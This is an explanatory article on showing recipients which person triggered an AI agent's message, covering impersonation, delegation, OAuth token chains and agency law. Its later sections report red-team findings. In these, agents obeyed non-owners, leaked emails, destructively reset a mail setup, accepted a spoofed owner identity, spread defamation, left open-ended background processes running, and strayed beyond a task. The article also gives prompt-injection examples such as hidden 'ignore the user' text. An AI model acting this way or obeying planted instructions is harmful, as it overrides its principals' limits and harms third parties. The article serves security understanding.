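# Invoker attribution: showing recipients who triggered an AI agent's message

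## Whose name appears when an AI agent sends a message

Invoker attribution means showing the recipients of an AI agent's message which person triggered it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email, posting in a chat channel, editing files or placing orders. The invoker is the person whose request or standing instruction triggered the action, and a recipient is anyone who receives the message or is addressed by it. Many recipients have never used the agent, and some don't know it exists until its message arrives.

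Nobody needed a term for invoker attribution while assistants only answered the person typing. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online login), distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to take action on outside services. This ability lets agents send messages to third parties, and those messages may appear under the invoker's name, the agent's name, or both. The choice of name depends largely on how the agent logs in, which its owner usually decides. The owner is the person or organisation that set up the agent and is responsible for its operation.

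### From a request to a name

When a person types a request, the agent's software passes the text to the model along with a list of tools, describing what each tool does and what inputs it needs. South gives sending an email and querying a database as typical examples. The model then produces a tool call, which is structured text that specifies one tool and its inputs, such as a tool for sending messages with the recipient's address and the words to send. Ordinary software carries out the call. It logs in to the mail or chat system with a credential, a secret such as a password or a digital token that proves which account is making the request. The mail or chat system looks up the account and puts its name on the message.

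The name on a message comes from the credential used to send it, and the model may never handle that credential. In Claude Tag, a workplace agent from the AI company Anthropic, the model works in an isolated environment that holds no keys, and a proxy at the boundary adds the credential to each outgoing request, according to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*. A model can type "Marta asked me to send this" into the body of a message, but that is ordinary text and may be wrong.

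On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, one app can appear under two different names. If the app posts a comment with a credential that a user has granted it, GitHub displays the user's photo with a small badge for the app. If the app logs in as itself, GitHub attributes the comment to the app. An email can even carry the name of someone who had nothing to do with it. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* describes a type of credential that lets a program send mail as any user in the organisation, once an administrator has consented.

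### Lee, Marta and the supplier's bank details

Suppose a company runs one agent for all its staff, under the account name Office Agent. Lee, who works in accounts, receives this:

> Please update the bank details for supplier Norwood by 5 pm.

Marta in sales triggered the message by typing a request to the agent in her team's chat channel, which Lee does not belong to. Lee sees the text, the deadline and the name Office Agent, but nothing that connects the message with Marta or sales. The request may be ordinary, since suppliers do change banks, but it is also the kind a fraudster would send.

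Whether Lee can tell who triggered the message depends partly on where Marta made her request. If she had asked the agent in a channel Lee could read, Lee could have scrolled up and found the request. Anthropic points out that Claude Tag, which runs in the chat system Slack, works in threads open to everyone in the channel. Recipients can't scroll up to find the request when it was made in one place and the message arrives in another. They also can't do so when the message comes from a routine, a task that an agent runs on a schedule or in response to an event, because there is no new request to find.

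### Three arrangements

The same message could reach Lee in three ways, with the same text and a different name on it.

| Arrangement | Name on Lee's message | What Lee can tell | What Lee cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Marta | Whose account the message came from | That an AI agent sent it |
| Agent identity | Office Agent | That an AI agent sent it | Who asked for it |
| Delegation | Office Agent on behalf of Marta | That an AI agent sent it, and for whom | Whether Marta chose the wording, or saw it |

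**Impersonation** means that the agent acts through the user's account, so its actions look like the user's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is an internet standard for obtaining credentials that let one party act for another. It provides the standard definition, under which A impersonates B when A is "indistinguishable from B" within the rights that the credential carries. Parts of the identity system may keep track of the substitution, but the standard does not require it. The nearest equivalent in email is Microsoft's Send As permission, with which the recipient sees no sign that anyone but the named sender was involved.

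This arrangement has an obvious advantage for Lee, who sees a colleague's name on the message and can reply to that colleague. But it doesn't show the software's role. Marta may have typed only "sort out the Norwood payment problem", and the model may have added both the instruction about bank details and the 5 pm deadline. Lee would read them as Marta's own words.

**Agent identity** means that the agent acts through its own accounts, usually service accounts, which belong to a program rather than a person. Jones and colleagues define impersonation and delegation, and note that a party acting on its own behalf is doing neither. South expects an enriched form of service account to be the most likely pattern in companies in the near term.

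Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) offers two good reasons for an agent to have its own account, and although the company is explaining its own product, both apply to shared agents generally. First, agents now schedule their own future tasks and react to events after the person behind the request has gone offline. Second, when several people steer one agent in the same channel, no single person's permissions are always the right ones to use. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group channel. The officer may see salary data that most of the channel may not, so an agent running on the officer's permissions can disclose salaries to everyone there. Giving the agent its own account, with access that suits the whole channel, removes that risk. It also removes Marta's name from Lee's screen, so a sensible decision about access can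 hide her without anyone having chosen to.

**Delegation** means that the record names both the user who gave the authority and the agent that used it. In Jones and colleagues' terms, A (here, the agent) keeps its own identity and represents B (the user). South wants delegation to replace impersonation but concedes that no popular protocol yet supports agents that several people share. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a planned project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and lists how to handle "on behalf of" delegation as an open question.

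Putting two names on a message is much older than AI agents. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the specification for email, provides a "From" field for the author and a "Sender" field for whoever transmits the message, such as a secretary who sends a letter for someone else. Microsoft's mail system shows recipients both names when a delegate has the Send on Behalf permission. For a group's mail, Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online* gives the wording as the delegate's name, then "on behalf of", then the group's name. The line in the table borrows that form, but the fit with AI agents is imperfect. Resnick defines the author as the person or system responsible for the writing. By that definition, an agent that turns Marta's six words into a finished instruction is arguably the author, unlike a secretary who sends a dictated letter, and email has no separate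 field for the person who asked for the message.

A name on a delegated message also doesn't guarantee that the named person wanted it sent. One reason is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to language models, which do not enforce a security boundary inside the prompt. *Artificial intelligence prompt injection*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, describes a user asking for a summary of a document in which hidden text tells the model to ignore the user and list any confidential content it can see. If the tool can also send email, the damage can extend beyond a bad summary. Marta might have asked Office Agent only to summarise her inbox, and a forged email from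 "Norwood" could have made it send Lee's message. Her name would still be on that message under delegation, as it would under impersonation.

Strictly speaking, the name on a delegated message is that of the person whose authority the agent used. This is often the invoker, but with a shared agent it may be someone else. For example, a junior analyst could ask a question of an agent that runs on the chief financial officer's permissions. In its records of past runs, the agent software OpenClaw lists the invoker separately from the "represented subject", the party the agent acts for.

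Separating the two also lets a company name the invoker without adopting delegation. Office Agent could keep using its own accounts and permissions, and the message could include the extra line "Requested by Marta, Sales". Lee would learn who had asked, and Marta would not give the agent any of her access.

### Why an audit log does not help Lee

Marta's name may already be in the company's audit log, a record of actions kept for administrators. Some of these logs identify the invoker. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes one that covers the last 180 days of agent activity and includes a field for the person who initiated each event. Only the owners of an enterprise account can use it, so an accounts clerk would not have access.

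Other logs do not record the name conveniently. Claude Tag has an activity page, also for the organisation's owners, that shows who created each routine. For everything else, Anthropic states that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked", so an investigator has to work back from the traces the action left in other systems, most of which record it under the agent's service account. Impersonation creates the opposite problem. South observes that logs often record an agent's action exactly as if the user had performed it, so even the administrator cannot tell the two apart.

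Even a perfect log would not help Lee in time. South values detailed logs for debugging, compliance and forensic work, which all happen after the event, but Lee has only until 5 pm. Lee could ask an administrator to look up the message, but people do that when they are already suspicious, and a message that looks routine gives them no reason to be. If the agent had written to someone at Norwood instead, that person would have no administrator to ask.

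Much of the technical work on agent identity addresses the administrator's problem. Booth and colleagues want to link user identities to agents to "maintain accountability", and their proposed areas of work cover identification, authorisation, delegation, logging and data tracking. They do not cover what the recipient of a message sees. A company could do all of this work and Lee would still see the words "Office Agent".

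### Naming the invoker is more than disclosing an AI

Invoker attribution differs from AI disclosure, which tells people that a message came from a machine. The name Office Agent already tells Lee this, so a notice reading "This message was generated by AI" would add almost nothing, and Lee would still not know who wanted the bank details changed. Impersonation puts a person's name on the message but doesn't disclose that an AI sent it. GitHub's audit log records both facts in separate fields, one for the actor being an agent and the other for the person who started it.

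The position paper *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* also calls for third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that it has permission for the action in question. Permission matters to Lee as well, because "Requested by Marta, Sales" would show who asked but not whether anyone in sales has the authority to change a supplier's bank details.

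Showing Lee that line anyway has three claimed benefits. Marta's name would give Lee context for judging the message and someone to contact before acting on it. Knowing that their names would appear would also deter insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access to a company's systems, from using the agent to send messages they would not send themselves.

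## Who counts as the invoker

All three benefits depend on the label naming the right person, and half a dozen people can have some claim to be named on a single message. Defining the invoker as the person whose request or standing instruction triggered the action excludes most of them.

The invoker is a person, so when one program triggers another, the invoker is the most recent person in the chain of triggers. The request or instruction must have come through a channel where the agent takes instructions, such as a chat thread or the agent's own mailbox. Someone who wrote a document that the agent merely read is not the invoker, even if the document contained orders. "Set off" refers to the latest instruction that the action carried out, which rules out the people who built the agent months earlier. The definition does not require the invoker to have wanted the message, seen it, or had any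 right to ask for it.

Several other roles are easy to confuse with the invoker's. In the Norwood message, they might fall to these people:

| Role | What the person does | In the Norwood message |
|---|---|---|
| Invoker | Gives the instruction that sets off the action | Marta |
| Owner | Sets the agent up and answers for its running | The company's IT department |
| Operator | Keeps the agent running from day to day | An IT administrator |
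| Author of the words | Composes the text | Mostly the model |
| Approver | Permits an action that is waiting for consent | Marta's manager, if the company requires approval |
| Source of authority | Supplies the permissions that the action uses | The IT department, which gave Office Agent its accounts |

Someone who runs a personal agent at home usually holds most of these roles. The distinctions start to matter when a company shares one agent among its staff.

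### Three tests that can disagree

When Lee asks who is behind a message, the question could mean who caused it, whose authority it used, or who can answer for it. Someone who can answer for a message can explain why it went out and correct or withdraw it. If Marta had found out about the new bank herself and emailed Lee from her own account, "Marta" would have been a fair answer to all three questions.

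When an agent sends a message, the tests can identify three different parties. Suppose Dan, who manages the Norwood account, received a letter about the new bank and asked Marta to pass on the details while he was travelling. Marta caused the message because she typed the request to the agent. Dan never instructed the agent, and Marta could have refused to help him. The message used the authority of the IT department, which gave Office Agent the right to write to accounts. Only Dan can answer for the bank details, because only he has seen the letter.

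Invoker attribution uses the cause test. Software can usually record who caused a message because the request comes from a logged-in account, but login records don't show who understands a supplier's banking arrangements. The person named may therefore not be the one Lee most needs. Marta's name is useful here mainly because she can send Lee to Dan.

### Secretaries and principals

Besides "From" and "Sender", email has an optional "Reply-To" field, which Resnick provides for the address where the author would like replies to go. A secretary could send a manager's letter and direct the answers to a third colleague, and the message would show all three people. According to Resnick, if a message has no "Sender" field, the author sent it personally. A missing invoker has no settled meaning. It could mean that the agent acted on a schedule, or that the software didn't record who asked.

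Paper letters have a similar convention. A secretary who signs for an absent manager writes "p.p.", short for the Latin *per procurationem*, and both names appear on the page. The reader learns who signed and whose authority the signer claims, but can't tell whether the manager read the letter.

Agency law, the body of law about people who act on behalf of others, has more developed rules for a missing name. Lawyers call the person whom an agent represents the principal, and whoever the agent deals with the third party. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains how responsibility for a contract depends on what the third party knows:

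- If the agent names the principal and has authority, the contract is between the principal and the third party.
- If the third party knows that there is a principal but not who it is, the principal is "unidentified", and the agent becomes a party to the contract as well.
- If the third party does not know that there is a principal at all, the principal is "undisclosed", and the third party deals with the agent as though the agent were responsible for performance.

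A supplier who does not know the buyer's identity cannot judge whether the buyer will pay, so the supplier is probably relying on the agent too.

A message that carries only the name Office Agent resembles the unidentified case, since Lee can guess that some person is behind it. If the software impersonated Marta, Lee would know who she is but have no idea that an agent was acting for her. A chart in Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) sorts cases by whether the third party knows the principal's identity and whether they know that the agent is an agent. Impersonation by software comes close to the combination it marks "Not possible", in which the third party knows the first but not the second.

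When the principal's name is missing, the law makes the agent liable. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a failure to pay, where the third party can sue the agent, the only person it knows exists. This works for a human broker, who has a name, an address and some money, but not for software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person consents to act for another, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise describes a capacity "in one person". Office Agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it owns nothing it could use to pay damages.

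A court may still hold the organisation behind the software liable. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a principal can be liable for harm to a third party even when the agent departs from instructions. If courts extend that rule to software, Norwood might recover a misdirected payment. But the rule would not identify the person who asked, and it is little use to Lee, who works for the organisation.

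Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law will need to tie every AI action to some human principal, which they call "thin" identity. ("Thick" identity would tell the AI agents themselves apart, so that the law could penalise each one directly.) They compare thin identity to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. They also expect resistance, because anyone who uses an AI agent risks liability and would prefer its actions to be hard to trace. Such resistance is a greater concern on the open internet than inside a company, where the employer controls the logins.

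Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. An A-corp could hold property and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. This would restore the law's fallback, since there would again be someone with assets to sue. But the certificate would identify the owner, and Lee already knows who owns Office Agent. Arbel and colleagues want to reach the humans "most able to control" an AI, which is closer to identifying who can answer for a message than who caused it.

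### Threads, routines and chains of agents

The cause test is easy to apply when one person types one request, but in a shared thread it can single out someone who contributed very little. Suppose Marta writes, "Norwood has changed banks, please tell accounts." Dan adds that it must happen by 5 pm, and Priya, their manager, writes, "Send it." Priya is the invoker because she gave the latest instruction, although she supplied none of the facts. The American Law Institute allows several people to appoint one agent together, as "coprincipals", and Resnick allows several authors in the "From" field as long as the message also names one sender. A label could follow the email pattern and read "Sent at Priya's request, with instructions from Marta and Dan."

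The software has to record those names as it acts, because it may be impossible to work them out later. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, describe an agent that reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report. Grouping the five log entries by time gives an investigator one task, grouping them by tool gives two, and grouping them by trace (a chain of linked software calls) gives five. All three readings fit the log. Mishra and Sharad prove that if a log doesn't record whose grant of authority an action used, different ways of assigning actions to people produce exactly the same log.

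A routine can keep running after its creator leaves. Imagine that Tom set Office Agent to send accounts a list of supplier changes every Monday, then left the company in June. He is still the invoker, because nobody has given a later instruction. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent loses its actual authority when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal no longer consents. Its "apparent authority" lasts as long as a third party can reasonably believe that it still has permission. The parallel is loose, since Tom was acting for the company, but Lee, who receives the list, is much like the third party because the list looks the same in July as it did in May. If Priya has taken over the routine, an accurate label would read "Weekly routine created by Tom, who left in June; now run by Priya". If nobody has, the label should show that, and the company should probably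 switch the routine off.

People can also create routines without meaning to. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines, then invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The team was looking for single examples of failure, so its cases show what can happen, not how often. In one test, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to monitor a file. Ash started two background programs that had no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. If those programs had sent messages, the researcher would have been the invoker of those messages indefinitely because of one casual request.

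An agent may reply without being asked. Suppose Lee asks a colleague in a chat channel whether Norwood's form has arrived, and Office Agent answers. Lee's question prompted the reply, but Lee was not addressing the agent, so the label should not name Lee as the requester. The agent replied under a standing instruction from Priya that lets it join in, so the label should read "Automatic reply, switched on for this channel by Priya". If the behaviour is a default that nobody in the company chose, the message has no invoker. An accurate label would then read "Automatic reply, not requested by anyone" and list the owner as a contact.

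Agents may act on their own less often than they seem to. OpenClaw prompts each agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, which can include answering email. Yet Shapira and colleagues found that their agents very rarely used this feature to act on their own, and usually asked for detailed instructions. Faulty scheduling may explain part of that. Most of the actions that seemed autonomous still involved a person, for example one who restarted a failed job or told the agent to check its email.

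One agent can also instruct another. A researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to respond to each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. During it, the agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. The researcher is still the invoker on the ninth day, provided that the software has kept their name attached to the exchange. A label on one of Flux's later posts should read "Sent in reply to Ash, in an exchange that [researcher's name] started nine days ago", because the age of the request matters here as much as the name.

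As a chain of agents gets longer, the person who started it may be less able to explain what it did. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who taps "Yes" when an AI app offers to speed up the home internet. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection, and the user can't explain how that happened.

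### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

Shapira and colleagues call anyone without administrative control over an agent a "non-owner". Each of their agents had one owner, so requests from other people deserved some suspicion. In a company, almost everyone who uses a shared agent, including Marta, is a non-owner whom the agent is meant to serve. Lee would learn very little from the owner's name, so the label has to show which non-owner made the request.

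The agents in the experiment were not selective about whom they obeyed. Doug and Mira carried out most of what non-owners asked, including moving files and running commands. After a researcher pleaded that time was running out, Ash provided a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number but supplied the whole email that contained it.

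In another case, a non-owner asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its entire mail setup after the non-owner had twice approved the idea. Ash lost its own access, but the email survived on the provider's server. The non-owner caused the damage, using permissions that the owner had given Ash. The owner learned of this only afterwards and had to reinstall the mail software. Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the person who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent, but leave the question open. If Ash had written to its contacts at the non-owner's request, the label should have named that person and added "not the agent's owner".

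Agents can also be wrong about who is asking. One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In a channel where the researcher had already been talking to Ash, the agent detected that the account still had the researcher's permanent user ID and refused to comply. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name without checking further. The researcher then got it to delete the files that held its memory and configuration, change its own name and reassign administrative access.

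In a later test, a researcher used the same trick, posing as the owner, and falsely told Ash that a named man was trying to harm people. The researcher asked Ash to spread the word. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and several people contacted the researcher within minutes. A label based on the identity Ash had accepted would have put the owner's name on a defamatory message, while one based on the user ID would have shown the account that made the request.

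Even a user ID identifies an account, not the person using it. Another researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. Strictly, then, a label can only guarantee which account a request came from, as in "Requested from Marta's account".

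### When the invoker never asked for the message

With prompt injection, the invoker and the person who caused the message can be different people. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit the document, added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash emailed Flux to try to make it shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the researcher had planted their names on a list of banned members. The researcher had reminded Ash to check the document, and so was both the invoker and the author of the instructions. If the owner had innocently given that reminder instead, the owner would have been the invoker of an email that the researcher had planned.

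If a forged email from "Norwood" took over Marta's agent while it was summarising her inbox and made it message Lee, Marta would be the invoker, because her request for a summary was the last instruction to arrive through a proper channel. In any ordinary sense, though, the forger would have caused the message.

Mishra and Sharad argue for attributing such an action to Marta's grant of authority anyway, because it used the permissions the grant supplied, whatever she intended. They keep one record of which action led to which and another of whose authority each action used. The same rule applies when an agent strays from its task without any attacker. In their example, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales file, searches customer records, opens a table of staff pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a large chat channel. All four actions are recorded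 under the one request, so an investigator can see everything it led to without first deciding what the user meant.

This makes sense for investigators, who need to find the damage before they can assign fault. But a recipient could easily take the same name as an endorsement. "Requested by Marta, Sales" would be false on the injected message and could get her blamed for it. "Sent during a task that Marta started" would be true even if the agent had departed from that task. Mishra and Sharad's system does not try to detect injection, so the weaker wording is the safer default unless the company has another reliable way to detect it. "Approved by Marta" should appear only if she saw the finished text and agreed to it. If an investigation later uncovers the injection, the company could send Lee a correction: "Marta did not request this message. The instruction came from an email in her inbox."

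Sometimes the software will have no name to show. Mishra and Sharad's system routes the agent's tool calls through a checkpoint, which marks an action "unbound/unknown" if it arrives without a record of whose authority it used. The message could tell recipients the same thing. "Requester unknown" is less helpful to Lee than Marta's name, but it gives Lee more reason to check the bank details than "Office Agent" alone.

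## How the invoker's name travels from the request to the message

Before Lee can read Marta's name on a message from Office Agent, the name has to pass through several systems, which different companies may run. It goes through five steps:

1. The chat platform authenticates Marta, which means that it checks her login.
2. The agent's software binds her request to a session, its working record of one conversation or task.
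3. The session obtains a token, a digital credential that usually lasts minutes or hours.
4. The tool call that sends the message carries the token.
5. The receiving system displays a name to Lee.

Software can lose the name or replace it with the wrong one at any of these steps. The message usually goes out anyway, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

### From Marta's login to the agent's session

Marta logs in to the chat platform with her work account, so the platform can identify the account that sent her messages. When she writes to the agent, the platform notifies the agent's software. *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent*, a guide from Keycard, which sells access controls for AI agents, explains that Slack can prove that it sent the notification and tell the agent which Slack user wrote the message. No later step has better evidence of who asked, because this evidence comes from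 a login, not from anything a person or model typed.

The evidence identifies Marta's Slack account, though, and other systems use different identifiers for her. The agent's software has to match them, which fails if she has no account in the other system. Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, has recorded this fault in its own customer-support product, where Slack users can raise a ticket through a "Virtual Agent". If the user has an active Atlassian account, the ticket names them as the reporter or includes a comment that begins "Raised on behalf of". If not, the ticket lists the reporter as "Assist" and does not capture the Slack user's identity, so the staff who handle it have trouble working out who the customer is.

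After the software matches the accounts, the session has to keep Marta's name attached to her request. This is simple when one person talks to one agent, but a chat thread can have many participants. Claude Tag runs one session per thread, according to Anthropic, so a session can contain requests from several people.

Junior, a Slack agent from the software company Sentry, had a bug that could attribute a request to the wrong person because it treated each thread as having only one requester. At the start of a thread, Junior gave its model background information that included the agent's skills, its settings and the requester's identity. Later messages in the thread reached the model without their senders' identities. Suppose Marta starts a thread and Dan makes a request in it the next day. The model's history identifies only Marta as a requester, so when the model adds a line beginning "Action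 taken on behalf of" to its work for Dan, it fills in Marta's name.

Junior's instructions already correctly defined the requester as the person asking now, who might not be the person who first reported the problem, but the model had no data showing who was asking now. One attempted fix removed the old background block from the history, which made the software insert a new one with the current requester in it. This also resent all the skills and settings, and it still didn't identify the senders of the other messages in the thread. A more thorough fix attaches a short block to every message with the sender's user name and permanent user ID.

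Junior also had trouble identifying people who had spoken earlier in a thread. If their names were missing from the stored messages, they could all be labeled "user" in the model's input, and the model couldn't tell who had reported a problem and who was asking for a fix. Falling back to each person's Slack ID would at least have distinguished them.

Other developers could easily make the same mistake. When the Junior bug came to light, OpenAI's older developer interface had an optional name field on each message, but its newer one and Anthropic's had no dedicated field. Developers who wanted to identify the speaker to the model had to add the names themselves, often by putting them at the start of each message.

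Even when a session is attributed to the right person, the agent's input can mix that person's request with other people's words. Keycard describes an example agent that loads up to 200 earlier messages from a thread and places them before the requester's own. Anyone in the channel could have written those messages, and one of them might contain a planted instruction. Running the agent on the requester's permissions limits what it can reach if it follows such an instruction, but the resulting action still goes out under the requester's name.

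### A token with two names

The agent now needs a credential to send the message, and products that use agent identity drop the invoker's name at this point. Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, lets a company attach a service credential to an agent. The agent then runs with the same permissions "for every invoker", so Marta's name reaches Lee only if it is sent separately.

OAuth token exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues, can keep both names. The agent's software sends two tokens to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues credentials. A "subject token" represents Marta and an "actor token" represents Office Agent. The server checks both and issues a new token, whose readable part might look like this:

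```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://chat.company.example",
  "exp": 1796400000,
  "scope": "messages.send",
  "sub": "marta@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "office-agent"
  }
}
```

Each line is a "claim", the server's statement about the token or the people it concerns. The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the chat system that should accept it. The "exp" claim gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970, which here is 4 pm UTC on 4 December 2026. The "scope" claim limits the token to sending messages. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies Marta as the person whose authority the token carries, and "act" (actor) identifies Office Agent as the party using that authority.

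The server normally signs the token. If a program changed "marta" to "priya", the signature would no longer match, and the chat system could reject the token. The chat system can read the agent's and Marta's names from the token and display "Office Agent on behalf of Marta" without relying on anything the model wrote.

The actor token is optional in the request, but delegation is impossible without it. If a developer leaves it out, the server can issue a token with Marta in "sub" and no "act" claim, and Lee's screen will show a message from Marta. Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee two names either, because the server's policy determines whether the issued token includes both parties. The standard also allows Marta's token to include a "may_act" claim, which identifies a party permitted to act for her, so the server can check that the agent may represent her.

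Jones and colleagues also advise companies to put as little personal data as possible in tokens, which can mean leaving the user anonymous or using a pseudonym. This helps protect privacy, but a chat system that receives "user-4821" needs access to a staff directory before it can show Lee a name.

The "sub" claim is not always enough to identify the invoker, because it identifies the source of the agent's authority, which may not be the invoker. When Office Agent uses its own accounts, "sub" contains Office Agent. The standard has no separate claim for the invoker. A company could add one, such as "requested_by", but other organisations' systems would not be able to interpret it.

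Tokens can also produce a more convincing version of the Junior bug. Suppose the session obtains the token above for Marta's request at 3 pm, and Dan makes a different request in the same thread at 3.20. The token is still valid, so badly written software could reuse it. Lee would then receive the message Dan requested with Marta's name on it, and every signature would be valid.

Someone who steals an ordinary token can misuse it in the same way. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources on standards and products, describes a safer kind of token. Each use requires a fresh signature over details of the request, made with a private key held by the legitimate agent, so a thief can't use a copied token without that key. This doesn't prevent misuse by the careless software in Dan's case, because that software has the key.

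### Where the tool call loses the name

The token has to reach the system that sends the message. Many agents use their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside software. The agent connects to an MCP server, which logs in to the final system, such as GitHub or Salesforce. South noted in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised this login and that developers often built their own method. If the MCP server logs in with its own account for every user, the final system doesn't receive Marta's token.

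Older systems, such as a twenty-year-old accounting package, cause a similar problem. South recommends placing a gateway in front of them to exchange an agent's detailed token for the simple API key (a fixed password for programs) that the old system accepts. This is practical, but an API key typically belongs to one application and has no place for Marta's name, so the gateway would have to record her name somewhere else.

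Otsuka and colleagues point out that MCP also lacks a verifiable link between a tool call and the consent or policy decision that justified it. An investigator might therefore find Marta's request in one log and the message to Lee in another, with nothing to prove that the request led to the message.

### Adding a second agent

Suppose Office Agent passes the job to Payments Agent, which specialises in supplier accounts and sends the message to Lee. It can exchange the first token for a new one, in which the names look like this:

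```
{
  "sub": "marta@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "office-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" claim identifies the current actor, Payments Agent. Office Agent, which acted earlier, is now one level down. A third agent would push both down another level, while Marta would stay in "sub" as long as every exchange kept her there.

Jones and colleagues require a receiving system to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow an action. Earlier actors in the history are "informational only". The chat system can therefore use Office Agent's name in a label, such as "Payments Agent on behalf of Marta, via Office Agent". But it can't refuse the message just because Office Agent is in the chain, even if the company has barred Office Agent from contacting accounts. To enforce that ban,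 the authorisation server would have to refuse Payments Agent's request for a new token.

The nested claims also don't prove to the chat system that the chain is complete, because they are the authorisation server's account of what happened and Office Agent has signed nothing. The standard doesn't specify how servers should build a chain or check it across several exchanges. Nor does it specify what to do when one agent exchanges a token twice, which can make the agent appear twice in a row. One developer may keep the duplicate and another may merge the entries, so the same chain of work could produce different histories.

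### What longer chains lack

South argues that when a request passes through several agents, the system at the end of the chain must be able to verify both the last agent and the whole path back to the original user. Nested claims can describe this path but do not prove it. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles one handover well, but they write that by the third or fourth handover, no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised which agent to perform which action.

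Attribution is difficult partly because a long chain often crosses company boundaries. If Payments Agent contacts an agent at Norwood, and that agent contacts one at Norwood's bank, the bank has little reason to trust a token from Marta's employer. South describes a method, still in development, in which each organisation exchanges the incoming token for one of its own and carries the original user's identity forward. The bank would then rely on Norwood to vouch for Marta's identity, and Norwood would rely on her employer. The companies' logs may not help to verify that identity. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that makes such logs consistent, and they cite an industry survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between agents.

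Permissions should also narrow at each handover, so that an agent asked to look up an invoice cannot pay it. South calls this "scope attenuation". Otsuka and colleagues explain that it is hard to enforce because systems describe permissions in different terms, so a receiver can't mechanically check whether one set is narrower than another. Without that check, Marta's name could arrive attached to a payment that neither she nor her employer had authorised.

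Cancelling a request is harder still. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a single event that does not closely tie the new token to the old one. If Marta withdraws her permission after Payments Agent has obtained its token, that token may keep working until it expires. South considers some other token formats even harder to cancel, because an agent can make a narrower copy for another agent without contacting the issuer. There is then no clear way to tell every holder that permission has ended. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, which caps the number of messages it can send in Marta's name after she withdraws permission.

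Two proposals from 2026 would fill some of these gaps. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardizes OAuth. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several types of token and to classify each actor by kind. It was due to lapse on 1 November 2026.

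*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is the more ambitious proposal. Its June version expires on 17 December. It gives each piece of work an identifier that stays the same from the first agent to the last, and companies can choose between two kinds of evidence. With "declared" evidence, the receiver trusts the authorisation server to report the chain correctly. With "verified" evidence, each agent signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a cumulative commitment, a value that depends on the accepted steps so far. An auditor could use the proofs and the commitment to check whether a particular agent took part.

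Either kind can disclose the full chain, part of it, or only the current actor, which makes six combinations. A bank might need the full chain to approve a sensitive change, while a law firm might hide which specialists worked on a confidential deal. A receiver that sees only the current actor can't base a decision on earlier actors.

The verified version would have helped if Office Agent had later denied any part in the Norwood message. Lee would learn much less about Marta from it, because the agents sign for their own steps and "sub" keeps its existing meaning. The draft also doesn't cover whether the message's content is safe, so a message with a perfect chain of signatures could still carry an instruction that came from a forged supplier email.

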